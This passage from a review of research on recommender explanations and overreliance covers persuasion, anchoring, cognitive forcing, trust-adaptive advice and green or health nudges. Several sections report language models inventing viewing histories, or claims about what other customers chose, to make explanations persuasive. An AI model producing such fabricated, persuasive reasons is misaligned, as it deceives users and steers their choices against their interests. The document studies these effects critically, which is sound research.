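| Plain text | 1.38 | Too few usable answers | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| General text | 1.14 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.78 |
| Personal text | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.88 | 1.69 |

Personalised texts produced larger errors than general ones in the first three experiments, but the difference was statistically significant only for cameras. In the fourth, the two did about equally badly and the plain text did best. That result makes the plain text look better than it was, because its readers declined to predict 29% of the time and often chose the middle of the scale when they did predict. Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that personalisation was clearly detrimental in most cases. A safer reading is that personalisation made predictions worse for cameras and never clearly improved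 them.

People still often liked the personal texts. In the camera study, they rated the personal texts 3.27 out of 7 and the general texts 2.38. They declined to make a prediction 1.6% of the time after reading a personal text and 16.7% of the time after reading a general one. The personal texts thus made people more willing to form an opinion about a camera, but made that opinion less accurate. A shop that relied on customer surveys would probably choose the personal texts despite this loss of accuracy.

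Participants in every group underestimated the items on average, by 1.08 points for cameras with a personal text, so the errors did not come from overselling. The reviews they read next probably explain part of this, because 326 of the 370 camera reviews were favourable. The bar chart didn't oversell the cameras either, although the researchers had expected it to. Some participants distrusted unanimous praise, and one wrote that "there has to be some opposers".

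Even relevant features can mislead viewers. A favourite actor may have only a minor part, or may be good in one film and poor in the next. For the cartoons, the explanations named the voice actors, whose names meant little to viewers who would have recognised Bugs Bunny or Gromit at once. Still, some explanation was better than none for forming an opinion. In the fourth study, participants couldn't predict their liking from the title in 35.6% of cases, and this fell to 15.9% after they read an explanation of any kind.

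A friend's endorsement can also make an explanation personal. Sharma and Cosley showed 237 people unfamiliar musical artists whom their Facebook friends had "liked". Participants saw each artist's name and picture with one of five endorsements, and said how likely they were to check out the artist, from 0 to 10. At least three days later, 175 of them came back, listened to three songs each by some of the same artists, and rated them without seeing the endorsements again.

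| Endorsement | Likelihood of checking out the artist | Rating after listening |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a random friend | 2.08 | 4.57 |
| Number of friends | 2.12 | 4.14 |
| Number of Facebook users | 2.36 | 4.86 |
| Name of a close friend | 2.52 | 4.57 |
| Close friend's name and number of friends | 2.71 | 4.63 |

A close friend's name and a count persuaded people significantly more than a random friend's name or a count alone. The effect was small, and the listener's own habits and the artist mattered more. After people listened, their ratings no longer differed significantly between endorsements. The correlation between a person's ratings of an artist before and after listening was only 0.17, so the first rating accounted for about 3% of the variation in the second.

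This shows how little a listener can learn about music from a name, a picture and an endorsement. There was no group without endorsements, so the result doesn't show that they made people's predictions worse. The two questions also differ, since someone might try an artist to talk about it with a friend. Endorsements sometimes put people off. One participant immediately ruled out artists when the friend's taste seemed wrong, and admitted that this might have been a mistake. If so, it was a case of underreliance.

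Sharma and Cosley propose that a recommender should separately predict how likely a user is to try an item and how much she will like it. It would first exclude items she is unlikely to try, then recommend whichever of the rest she will probably like most. Persuasion helps the user in this design, because a good endorsement can make her likely to try an item she would enjoy, so the recommender keeps it.

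Language models can now write a personal explanation for every user at little cost. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, tested film recommendations by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 759 people in the United States. One group saw recommendations without explanations, another saw general explanations, and a third saw explanations that referred to films they had watched. An explanation for *Ready Player One*, for example, compared its contest to the one in *The Hunger Games*.

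Intention to watch averaged 4.70 out of 7 with the personal explanations, 4.53 with none and 4.31 with the general ones. A combined score for trust and understanding was also higher with a personal explanation (5.22) than with none (4.87). But the combined score for usefulness, which included whether the text helped people work out how much they would like the film, was almost the same with no explanation (5.24) as with either kind (5.27).

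That pattern looks more like persuasion than effectiveness. The model was instructed to highlight how the film appealed to someone with that viewing history, which may have contributed. However, the gain in intention over no explanation was modest. It was 0.24 points, just under twice its standard error, in a regression that accounted for several ratings from the same person. Nobody watched the recommended films, so the extra enthusiasm may have been justified. In interviews, some participants found the descriptions pushy or "over the top", much as Tintarev and Masthoff's participants had distrusted unanimous praise.

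### Selective explanations

An explanation can be misleading even if every statement in it comes from an honest review. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) varied only the mix of praise and criticism in the explanations and measured which films people chose. The 129 participants first marked which of 400 films they had seen and how much they had liked them. Three recommendation algorithms together then ranked the unseen films for each participant. In each of 12 tasks, participants chose one of three films to watch, one each from the top, middle and bottom thirds of their ranking.

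A neutral explanation listed two good points and two bad ones, all drawn from reviews. The researchers slanted the explanation for one film at a time, changing the balance to three to one or four to none, and kept the explanations for the other two films neutral. The table shows how often people chose each film.

| Predicted match | No explanations | All neutral | Positive slant on this film | Negative slant on this film |
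|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Middle | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Worst | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

With a positive slant, the share choosing the worst-matched film rose from 0.32 to 0.38. The paper describes this increase of 6 percentage points as a rise of almost 19%, which is the relative change. The 95% confidence intervals (±0.07 and ±0.09) overlap, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that the slant affected how often people chose the worst film. The effect on the middle film was larger, at 14 points.

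Neutral explanations alone raised the worst film's share from 0.26 to 0.32, moving it ahead of the middle film. Balog and colleagues suggest that hearing both good and bad points may encourage people to take a chance on a film. Slanted explanations raised the share by another 6 points, for a total increase of 12 points, or 46%, over the choices people made without explanations. The size of the harm therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and it isn't clear that a balanced explanation is a neutral one.

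People who chose the "worst" film may not have chosen badly, because the ranking was itself a prediction. Without explanations, people picked the top-ranked film only 43% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Some of them may have been better than the algorithms at predicting what they would like, but nobody watched the films, so this was not tested.

The format of explanations may matter for chatbots. Half of the explanations were lists with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons, and a language model had rewritten the other half as prose. When the slant was against the middle film, 19% of people still chose it after reading a list, compared with 40% after reading prose. The groups were small and the margins of error wide, but prose may well make a drawback less obvious than an icon does. In either format, the slant was most clearly helpful when it was against the worst film, where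 the best film's share rose to 50%.

### False explanations

A language model can also generate made-up reasons for a recommendation. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) calls an explanation misleading when it is both inaccurate and persuasive, and distinguishes two kinds of inaccuracy. An explanation fails on factuality if it states something false, as when a system recommends *The Bourne Identity* to a fan of *Casino Royale* because it is "also in Paris". It fails on faithfulness if it misrepresents how the system produced the recommendation. For example, an explanation might cite the film's spy hero when the system recommended the film because people who liked James Bond films also liked this one.

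These two failures harm the user differently. A false claim about the film can lead her to watch something she won't enjoy. The story about the spy hero is true of the film and may help her decide, even though the system never used it. But it may also make her believe that the system understands plots, and trust it when knowing which films sell together is no help. An unfaithful explanation can therefore be effective for one decision and still lead to overreliance later.

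People do not reliably notice when the reasons in an explanation are invented. In the user study in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, 216 participants rated explanations written by gpt-oss 120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For the factual version, the model received the actual chain of links behind a recommendation, such as the one from *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, through the drama category to the film *Dark Water*. For another version, the model received neither the user's history nor any information about the system. The prompt specified only that the reader was an occasional film viewer and that the explanation should make the system more transparent, so the model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre.

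Participants rated the invented explanations higher than the factual ones, with averages of 3.63 and 3.12 out of 5 across six qualities, including transparency and persuasiveness. The factual explanations may have scored lower because they gave true but weak reasons, such as "you watched a drama and this is a drama." They were also short, at about 28 words on average, and people tended to rate longer explanations higher. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants preferred the invented explanations because they were invented or because they were more detailed.

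The participants were also judging recommendations made for somebody else, after seeing three films from that person's history. A real user who had never watched one would more easily notice an explanation that praised her love of westerns. But she would be no better than the participants at spotting a false account of how the algorithm works, because she can't check that against her own memory.

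The same researchers had 14 language models rate the explanations. The models scored the invented explanations 3.55 and the others 2.61, a wider gap than in people's ratings. A designer who used these scores to screen out false explanations would choose the invented ones. Checking each statement against the user's history and the system's records seems more promising, and Maes and colleagues suggest such a fact-checking step. They also want experiments to record how much an explanation changes acceptance, since a false explanation that nobody believes does little harm.

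Maes and colleagues cite an online experiment by Valdemar Danry and others in which inaccurate explanations from a language model could persuade people more than accurate, honest ones. They attribute this to the model's ability to build a coherent argument for a wrong answer. A false explanation isn't limited to the reasons that exist, as an honest one is. Neither this experiment nor the one with gpt-oss followed people until they had tried a recommended item, so it is still unknown how often invented reasons lead people to choices they regret.

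### When a predicted rating changes the later rating

Asking people to rate an item after they have tried it helps only if that rating reflects the item, and the music experiment described earlier gives reason to doubt that it always does. In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues tested whether predicted ratings influence users' own ratings by changing the predictions that a film recommender displayed. According to lecture slides from the University of Michigan, the researchers raised some predictions at random, lowered others and left the rest alone. Users' ratings shifted in the same direction as the predictions. Even without such interference, users gave a film the same rating a second time in only about 60% of cases.

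Psychologists call this kind of pull anchoring, and it can make a bad prediction look good. Suppose a user would rate a film 5 out of 10 if she saw no prediction. The system predicts a 9, she expects a 9, and after watching she gives the film an 8. The before-and-after method records an overestimate of 1 point, so the prediction counts as effective. But the prediction was 4 points above the rating she would have given without it, and it raised her actual rating by 3 points.

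The inflated rating can then become part of the data the system uses for its next predictions. The University of Michigan slides note that manipulation can partly sustain itself this way. A company that checked its recommender's predictions against its customers' ratings would find that they agreed, and might not discover that the recommender had caused some of the agreement.

Anchoring can also cost people money. In experiments with digital songs, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found that randomly assigned recommendations, which had no connection to participants' tastes, changed how much they were willing to pay. Peitz and Sobolev model a related case, in which a seller profits by telling some buyers that a poor match is a good one. A buyer who overpays because of a recommendation loses money even if its influence wears off within a day.

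It is uncertain how long the effect lasts. Sharma and Cosley think the shift in the 2003 experiment was probably brief, because users saw the prediction while they were rating the film. In their own study, they therefore removed the endorsements and waited at least three days before asking for the second rating. By then, ratings did not differ significantly between endorsements, which is somewhat reassuring. But the study could not have detected a lift shared by all five endorsements, because everyone who rated the artists had seen one.

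A better test would randomly assign people to see either a raised prediction or an unaltered one, then ask both groups to rate the item some days later with the prediction hidden. If both groups give similar ratings but the group shown the raised prediction had expected to like the item more, the raised prediction caused overestimation. If that group also gives higher ratings, the prediction has changed the ratings that researchers would otherwise use to judge it.

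Tintarev and Masthoff's fourth experiment allows a rough version of this comparison, because each participant saw only one kind of text and then watched the films. Average ratings after watching were 4.76 for the plain text, 4.58 for the general text and 4.93 for the personal one. The kind of explanation therefore seems to have had little influence on how people judged a film they had just seen, although 48 participants are too few to rule out a modest effect. None of the texts included a predicted rating, and a specific number may well influence viewers more than an actor's name does.

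## Experiments on helping people reject bad advice

Most experiments on helping people reject bad advice use quizzes, diagnoses or simple judgements about text instead of shopping, because these tasks have known right answers and researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice. To test a film recommendation, researchers would have to wait for someone to watch the film, and seeing a predicted rating might change the rating that person gives. The experiments are still relevant to recommenders because they test whether a design helps people tell good suggestions from bad ones.

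### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Several early studies found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their results.

They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions right. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the answer.

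The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people scored 89% with the answer and confidence alone and 88% with an explanation added. This small difference combined two opposite effects, as explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes without help.

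An explanation can have this effect even when it contains evidence that it is wrong. In 2022, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a post. An algorithm scored three applicants accurately and the other three 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had affected each score. The researchers skewed the charts to match the faulty scores, so anyone who checked a chart against the CV could find, for example, that it treated an above-average final grade as a serious weakness.

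People noticed that something was wrong. Their own ratings differed from the faulty scores by an average of 27 points out of 100, compared with 15 for the accurate scores. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the faulty scores than those who didn't. The charts made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, against 2.58) but didn't make its faulty scores more surprising. This comparison was exploratory, though its result was in the same direction as those of Bansal and colleagues.

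Effort seems to partly explain why explanations help in some studies and not in others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a series of five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. By that standard, an explanation should help more with a dishwasher's width, which a shopper can check with a tape measure, than with a novel, which she would have to read.

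### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggested that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation improves. The researchers borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. Examples include a checklist and a rule that a doctor must rule out one alternative diagnosis before settling on the first.

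The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove and how often they followed the AI's wrong choice.

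| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but on the meals the AI got wrong, they still did far worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that on the three meals out of four that the AI got right, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to about 67%. The designs seem to have replaced some overreliance with underreliance. That would be worthwhile where bad advice harms people more than good advice helps them, as with the financial products and medical treatments discussed earlier.

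Users found the forcing designs significantly more complex, and people who trusted the AI more and liked the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, people who enjoy effortful thinking answered correctly despite wrong advice 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

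Asking people to decide first is the easiest of these designs to add to a website, but it backfired in a newer study, the student drop-out experiment described earlier. Spillner and colleagues showed 152 people the AI's suggestion immediately. The other 146 had to give their own answer first and could then change it. About half of each group also saw which three facts about the student best supported the suggestion.

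Deciding first significantly increased overreliance, with or without explanations. It multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by an estimated factor of about 1.6. Someone who would otherwise accept half of wrong suggestions would accept about 61% of them. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance, but they raised reported trust in the AI among people who decided first and slightly lowered it among those who saw the suggestion at once.

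The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs and compared them with plain explanations, so their main result isn't specifically about deciding first. The tasks also differed. A first decision protects someone only if it is right, and participants in the student task were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's answer. Some of those counted as overreliant may have made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer. The researchers suggest that people were more open to advice after working on a case themselves. Participants received a flat fee and knew that the students' futures didn't depend on them, so the result might not hold where people face consequences for their mistakes.

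Other results are mixed too. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of becoming violent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks. Before reading the AI's draft, participants saw its plan. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to say how the outcome would differ if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

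Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing the mental effort people reported. A shopping assistant could ask a similar question, such as "What has this suggestion assumed about how you'll use the camera?" But users thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a company that chose its prompts by customer satisfaction might well pick the less effective one. Combining the two exercises may have been worse than using one.

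### Adapting help to the user's trust

Interrupting everyone also slows down people who already judge the advice well. Bansal and colleagues tried to interrupt only where necessary. When their AI was confident, it explained only its own answer. When it was less confident, it also highlighted the best evidence for the other answer. It did this for 25 of the 50 reviews in each set, including 7 of the AI's 8 mistakes. People agreed with the AI less often on these reviews, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

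*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) instead adapted the AI's assistance to the user's trust. Lay participants answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and decided whether to switch. They then learned which answer was correct and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

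Doctors' trust in the AI at the end of one problem predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis on the next. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers used these ratings to decide what to show next. If trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer, and if trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. The counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23% when trust was high, and the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% when trust was low. Showing either kind all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance, but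 a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

Those experiments used a simulated AI. A further test on science questions used a real language model, Meta's small Llama 3.1. In that test, 30 people received adaptive help and 30 did not.

| | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
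| Correct decisions when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This is probably the most encouraging result for appropriate reliance, because the design reduced both kinds of error. However, the result is less conclusive than usual for a comparison of two randomly assigned groups. The help people received could change their later trust, so the high-trust moments in the two groups may have come from different kinds of people. The groups were also small.

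Applying the idea in a shop would be harder. Participants found out after every problem whether the AI had been right, but shoppers seldom get such prompt feedback. The system also needs a measure of how much the shopper trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of each session, but their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none of their methods reliably detected moments of high or low trust. A shop could ask customers directly, though few would want to answer after each suggestion.

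The researchers also warn that designers could use estimates of trust to manipulate people. A shop could use only the half of the method that raises acceptance, giving a customer more reasons to buy when she was doubtful but saying nothing when she was too trusting.

### Reasons for and against an item

Polleti, de Souza and Cozman (2020), in *Why should I not follow you?*, designed a recommender that gives a reason for and a reason against each item. To find a reason for an item, the system searches a database of facts for links between the item and the user, such as a phone having the same operating system as a laptop the user already owns. To find a reason against the phone, it collects the reasons for the other recommended phones and removes any that also apply to this one. If another phone has a long-lasting battery and the database lists no such advantage for the first phone, the system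 gives the other phone's battery as a reason against the first.

In a simulation with a university course recommender, this method found a reason against 85.1% of the recommendations. A stricter version, which required the reason to favour every alternative, found no reasons.

Reasons produced this way only compare the recommended items with each other. If all the recommended phones have poor cameras, the system won't warn the shopper about them. Gaps in the database can also produce false drawbacks, since a phone may have an excellent battery that nobody recorded. A user could ask a chatbot for a comparison table instead, but the table would depend on the same sort of data.

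Polleti and colleagues tested the idea on 31 undergraduates in a mock online shop. The students saw recommended smartphones, each with one reason in its favor, and chose a phone. They then saw a recommendation with a reason for and a reason against, and chose again. Fourteen (45%) changed their choice.

The 45% result shows that the second display, or the second chance to choose, influenced many students, but not that it improved their decisions. The students didn't use either phone, and the researchers had no independent measure of which phone suited each student. Some may have switched from a good phone to a worse one because the worse phone's single stated drawback sounded less serious. The experiment also had no group that chose twice from the same one-sided explanations, so some students may have switched because they were asked again. The second round also gave everyone information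 that was both more balanced and more extensive, and either difference could have influenced them.

A stronger experiment would randomly give shoppers either balanced or one-sided explanations of the same length, let them keep what they chose, and ask a few weeks later how well it suited them.

Balanced explanations could also include a warning that appears only when the user seems too ready to accept a suggestion. Researchers have tested the parts of this design separately. Balog and colleagues tested balanced explanations for films, and Polleti and colleagues tested them for phones, but neither study followed people after they chose. Evidence for the adaptive part comes from experiments on science questions and diagnoses, in which participants reported their own trust. None of these experiments tested an adaptive warning on people choosing a product.

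The timing of such a warning probably matters as much as its wording. In the trust experiments, constant counter-explanations worked less well than occasional ones. Shoppers may also learn to ignore a warning that appears with every product, as they may with a "Sponsored" label. A warning based on a checkable fact seems safest. If a customer asks for a quiet dishwasher and the suggested one is among the loudest in the shop, the system can tell her so without estimating how much she trusts it.

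### What carries over to matters of taste

The experiments with right answers deliberately avoided ambiguous cases. Bansal and colleagues kept only reviews that were clearly positive or negative, because they couldn't calculate anyone's accuracy on the rest. Hunsicker and colleagues had to construct their right answers, so they had six graduate students in occupational psychology rate twelve applications and used six on which the ratings were close together. This method works for job applicants, whose suitability depends partly on shared standards, but it wouldn't work for novels.

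Some of the findings probably still apply to matters of taste. If people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, they have no obvious reason to stop when the advice is about films rather than diagnoses. The result about effort should also apply to the parts of a choice that people can check in advance, such as a film's length or whether a holiday flat has a lift.

Deciding first could work better or worse with recommenders than in the student task. In that task, the AI was right slightly more often than participants' first answers (73% against 67%), so changing one's mind was often sensible. A recommender's user knows things about her own taste that the system hasn't recorded, which makes her first opinion more worth protecting. But she may have little to base it on, like the people in Sharma and Cosley's study who rated unfamiliar musicians before hearing them. Making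 a listener commit to such a guess seems unlikely to help her.

Reasons against an item also mean something different in matters of taste. A symptom that doesn't fit a diagnosis counts against it for every patient with that symptom, whereas a film's slowness may appeal to some viewers. A balanced explanation of a film can therefore leave the verdict to the viewer, as long as it describes the film accurately and doesn't assume which features she will dislike.

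For items that are quick to try, such as songs, researchers could still count both the bad suggestions people accept and the good ones they reject. People would first accept or reject each suggestion. Some days later, they would listen to all the songs, with the explanations hidden, and say which had been worth their time. Most studies of recommenders leave out the rejected items because people normally try only what they accept.

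### Whether a business would adopt these designs

In the earlier example, the shop's persuasive explanation sold 63 good items and 27 bad ones. If the shop adds a warning, the customer rejects 10 of those bad items but also 7 of the good ones. The shop earns 4 on each sale and loses 5 when an item doesn't suit her, so its profit falls from 225 to 207, while her gain rises from 360 to 390. The warning would raise the shop's profit only if each bad sale cost it more than 6.8.

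The example leaves out the delays that many of these designs cause and users' dislike of them. A shop that made people wait 30 seconds for each suggestion would lose some customers to competitors, including some whose decisions the delay would have improved. The designs that work best would also score worse in usability tests, if shoppers react as the participants in the meal experiment did.

However, some evidence suggests that being candid about a product's drawbacks can increase both trust and sales. Most students in the phone experiment agreed that reasons for and against gave them more confidence in the recommendations than reasons for alone. Many also said they were more inclined to follow them, although Polleti and colleagues had expected the reasons against to make the recommendations less persuasive. One student wrote that balanced recommendations "could influence me more into buying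 the product" because they made the student feel less misled. Balog and Radlinski's results for film explanations point the same way.

The evidence from the phone experiment is weak. Every student saw the balanced version second and was asked only whether it was better than the first, a question that encourages agreement. The comments are more informative, since several students wrote without prompting that they expected a shop to mislead them. Candour would be most valuable to a seller whose customers start out suspicious.

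An AI can also be candid by declining to advise. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, ran a preregistered experiment in which people made a series of personal finance decisions. One group's AI advised on every decision, while the other's openly withheld advice on some. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they received when the AI was selective, while people who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept less. The researchers attribute the difference to confident people finding it tiring to weigh their own judgement against advice every time.

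The advice in this experiment was always appropriate, so accepting more of it was an improvement, and exploratory results suggest that the confident participants made more accurate decisions. But the researchers chose at random which decisions the AI would skip, so selectivity made the advice more persuasive without making it better. A seller with poor products might also become more persuasive by occasionally declining to recommend anything, or by admitting to a trivial flaw.

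It also matters what the shop is candid about. In the phone experiment, the students had to choose a phone both times, and every reason against one phone was a reason for another on the list. A shop loses little by this kind of candour, because a customer who rejects one phone buys another. But it would lose a sale by telling her that her old phone is good enough. To test whether candour benefits the shop in that case, an experiment would have to let people leave without buying, then track their satisfaction and later purchases.

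## Experiments on nudges toward health and sustainability

Recommenders can also promote healthier food or less polluting products, and researchers have tested explanations written for that purpose. These explanations don't necessarily benefit the user, even if the cause is good. They may help her act on a goal she already has or tell her something new, but they may also just make her more likely to accept whatever they promote.

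### Greener coffee and hotels

*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) reports an experiment with 529 people. About half chose an instant coffee and the rest chose a hotel in Vienna. Participants first picked and ranked the features they wanted, such as a dark roast or a pool. They then saw four products in random order and chose the one they would consider buying. Two of the four had a green attribute, such as recyclable packaging for coffee or an environmental certificate for hotels. All four matched the participant's most important wishes equally well, and the researchers hid brands, prices and ratings.

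A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the explanations. One version covered only the person's preferences. The other three also mentioned the green attribute of the two greener products, which carried a badge as well. The plain version named the attribute, the benefit version described the good it does, and the social version said that other customers had chosen the product because of it. The last two columns of the table show differences from the first row on a seven-point scale.

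| Explanation | Chose a greener product | Satisfaction with the choice | Difficulty of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 51% | | |
| Plain | 54% | +0.07 | −0.21 |
| Benefit | 69% | +0.07 | −0.84 |
| Social | 67% | +0.04 | −0.40 |

The benefit and social versions significantly increased greener choices and made choosing easier. The plain version had no significant effect, though the margin of error ranged from a fall to about 41% to a rise to about 65%. No version significantly changed satisfaction.

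The plain version may understate the effect of information, because its prompt instructed the model not to explain the attribute. A traveller who has never heard of the "Green Key" certificate learns little from its name, whereas the benefit version explained what the certificate was for. But the results were similar for coffee, where the attribute was recyclable packaging and needed little explanation, so better information probably accounts for only part of the benefit version's effect.

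A more serious problem with the social version is that the model apparently made up its claims about other customers. The prompt asked for an observation about what similar customers had done, but supplied only the user's preferences and the product's attributes. One text stated that people browsing similar coffees had "widely chosen this product for its recyclable packaging". The researchers checked the environmental claims against product records and found support for 99.2% of them, but this check did not cover the claims about other customers. If those claims were made up, the 67% shows how well a false claim can persuade.

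The satisfaction scores are weak evidence that the nudge did no harm. Participants gave them right after a hypothetical choice, without trying the coffee or staying in the hotel. The nudge could hardly have led them to a worse match, because all four products matched equally well and the greener ones had no visible extra cost. Many participants were probably close to indifferent and used the green attribute to break a tie. That does them little harm, but a text about another attribute the operator wanted to promote might break the tie just as well.

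People with stronger environmental values chose greener products more often, and the explanations still had an effect after the researchers adjusted for those values. This adjustment doesn't show whether the explanations changed the choices of people with strong environmental values, weak ones, or both. Participants also reported their values after choosing, and picking a certified hotel may have made them feel more environmentally minded than usual.

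### Healthier recipes

Plain facts had a larger effect in *Tell Me Why* (2023), which tested short texts about recipes. In the first of two experiments, 502 people in the United States saw three pairs of Italian recipes. Each pair had a popular recipe and one from an algorithm that favoured healthy food, and people could reject both. Without any text, they chose the healthier recipe 38.1% of the time. The share was 43.0% with a separate text under each recipe, which was not a significant change, and 51.1% with texts that compared the two recipes.

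Some comparisons only stated which recipe had more fat or protein, and these increased healthier choices, perhaps because a comparison makes a fact easier to use. In the hotel experiment, by contrast, the explanations for uncertified hotels didn't mention that they had no certificate. But information can't explain the whole effect, because comparisons of popularity also increased healthier choices, even though they typically showed that the healthier recipe was less popular.

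More than half of the participants wanted to lose weight. If the texts worked mainly by helping people pursue their own goals, the version that mentioned those goals should have done well. It helped only with first courses, while warnings about health risks had a significant effect across all meals combined. In the second experiment, 504 people chose from each pair twice, first without a text and then with a comparison. People made healthier choices more often only for first courses, and the version about personal goals was not among those that worked. These results are weak evidence against the goal explanation, since only a small share of participants saw each version and some had no weight goal.

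The second experiment also suggests that the texts changed which reasons mattered to people. Before reading one, people who cared about taste were more likely to choose the popular first course or dessert. Afterwards, that link disappeared. The text may have reminded them of health concerns they had neglected, or distracted them from taste only until they sat down to eat. Nobody cooked or ate the food, so the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Like the earlier phone experiment, it also had no group that chose twice without reading a text.

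### Advice to buy less

In *Less is More*, Tran, Polat-Erdeniz and colleagues (2024) wrote messages encouraging people to buy fewer books, less salty fish or a smaller car. They asked 158 people, mostly students, to rank six messages about one of these products by how persuasive they were. Messages that cited experts ranked highest overall. Messages about what most customers do ranked lowest for food and cars, although similar claims changed choices in the coffee and hotel experiment. This may be because people are poor judges of what persuades them, but the messages also differed in other ways. Participants didn't choose any products, so the study can't show whether even the top-ranked message would change a decision.

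The messages also differed in what they offered the reader. One cited reviewers who found that two books overlapped by 90% and pointed to an article that covered the rest. If true, this is useful and saves the reader money. Another promised a 25% voucher for the next purchase if the reader removed a book from her basket, which is a financial incentive rather than a nudge and may encourage more buying later. The car messages mostly appealed to benefits for cities and the climate. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that such advice could reduce a company's sales.

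### Measuring whether a nudge helps

To find out whether a nudge helps people act on their own goals, researchers should ask about those goals well before the choice, ideally in a separate session and among unrelated questions. The invented figures below show why. Half of the participants said weeks before the choice that they wanted to travel more sustainably, and the other half said they didn't care.

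| | Wanted to travel sustainably | Didn't care | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greener choices without a green text | 60% | 42% | 51% |
| With a text that mainly helps people act on their goal | 90% | 48% | 69% |
| With a text that persuades everyone equally | 78% | 60% | 69% |

Both texts raise the overall share of greener choices from 51% to 69%, so researchers can see the difference between their effects only by splitting the results by the earlier answers.

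To test whether persuasive text works by giving people new information, researchers need another group that reads the same facts, fully explained but without the persuasive wording. If that group makes the same choices, the facts were enough. For a stricter test, researchers could ask people beforehand how much extra they would pay for a certified hotel, then see whether the text leads them to pay more than that.

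### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein hold that a nudge should make people better off, as judged by themselves. People forget things, put them off and lack information, so a change in presentation can help them do what they already want. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, compares such nudges to satellite navigation, which suggests a route to the driver's own destination and lets her ignore it. A recipe site that puts lighter dishes first for someone who has asked to lose weight would work the same way.

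The standard also covers people who struggle with self-control, such as a smoker who wants to quit and welcomes the graphic warnings on the packet. In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control, and 70% said they did. The economist Robert Sugden objects that the question set a very low bar and began with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. His reply, *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2017), suggests counting the people who use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers locked about 3,000 accounts a week using a button that shut them out.

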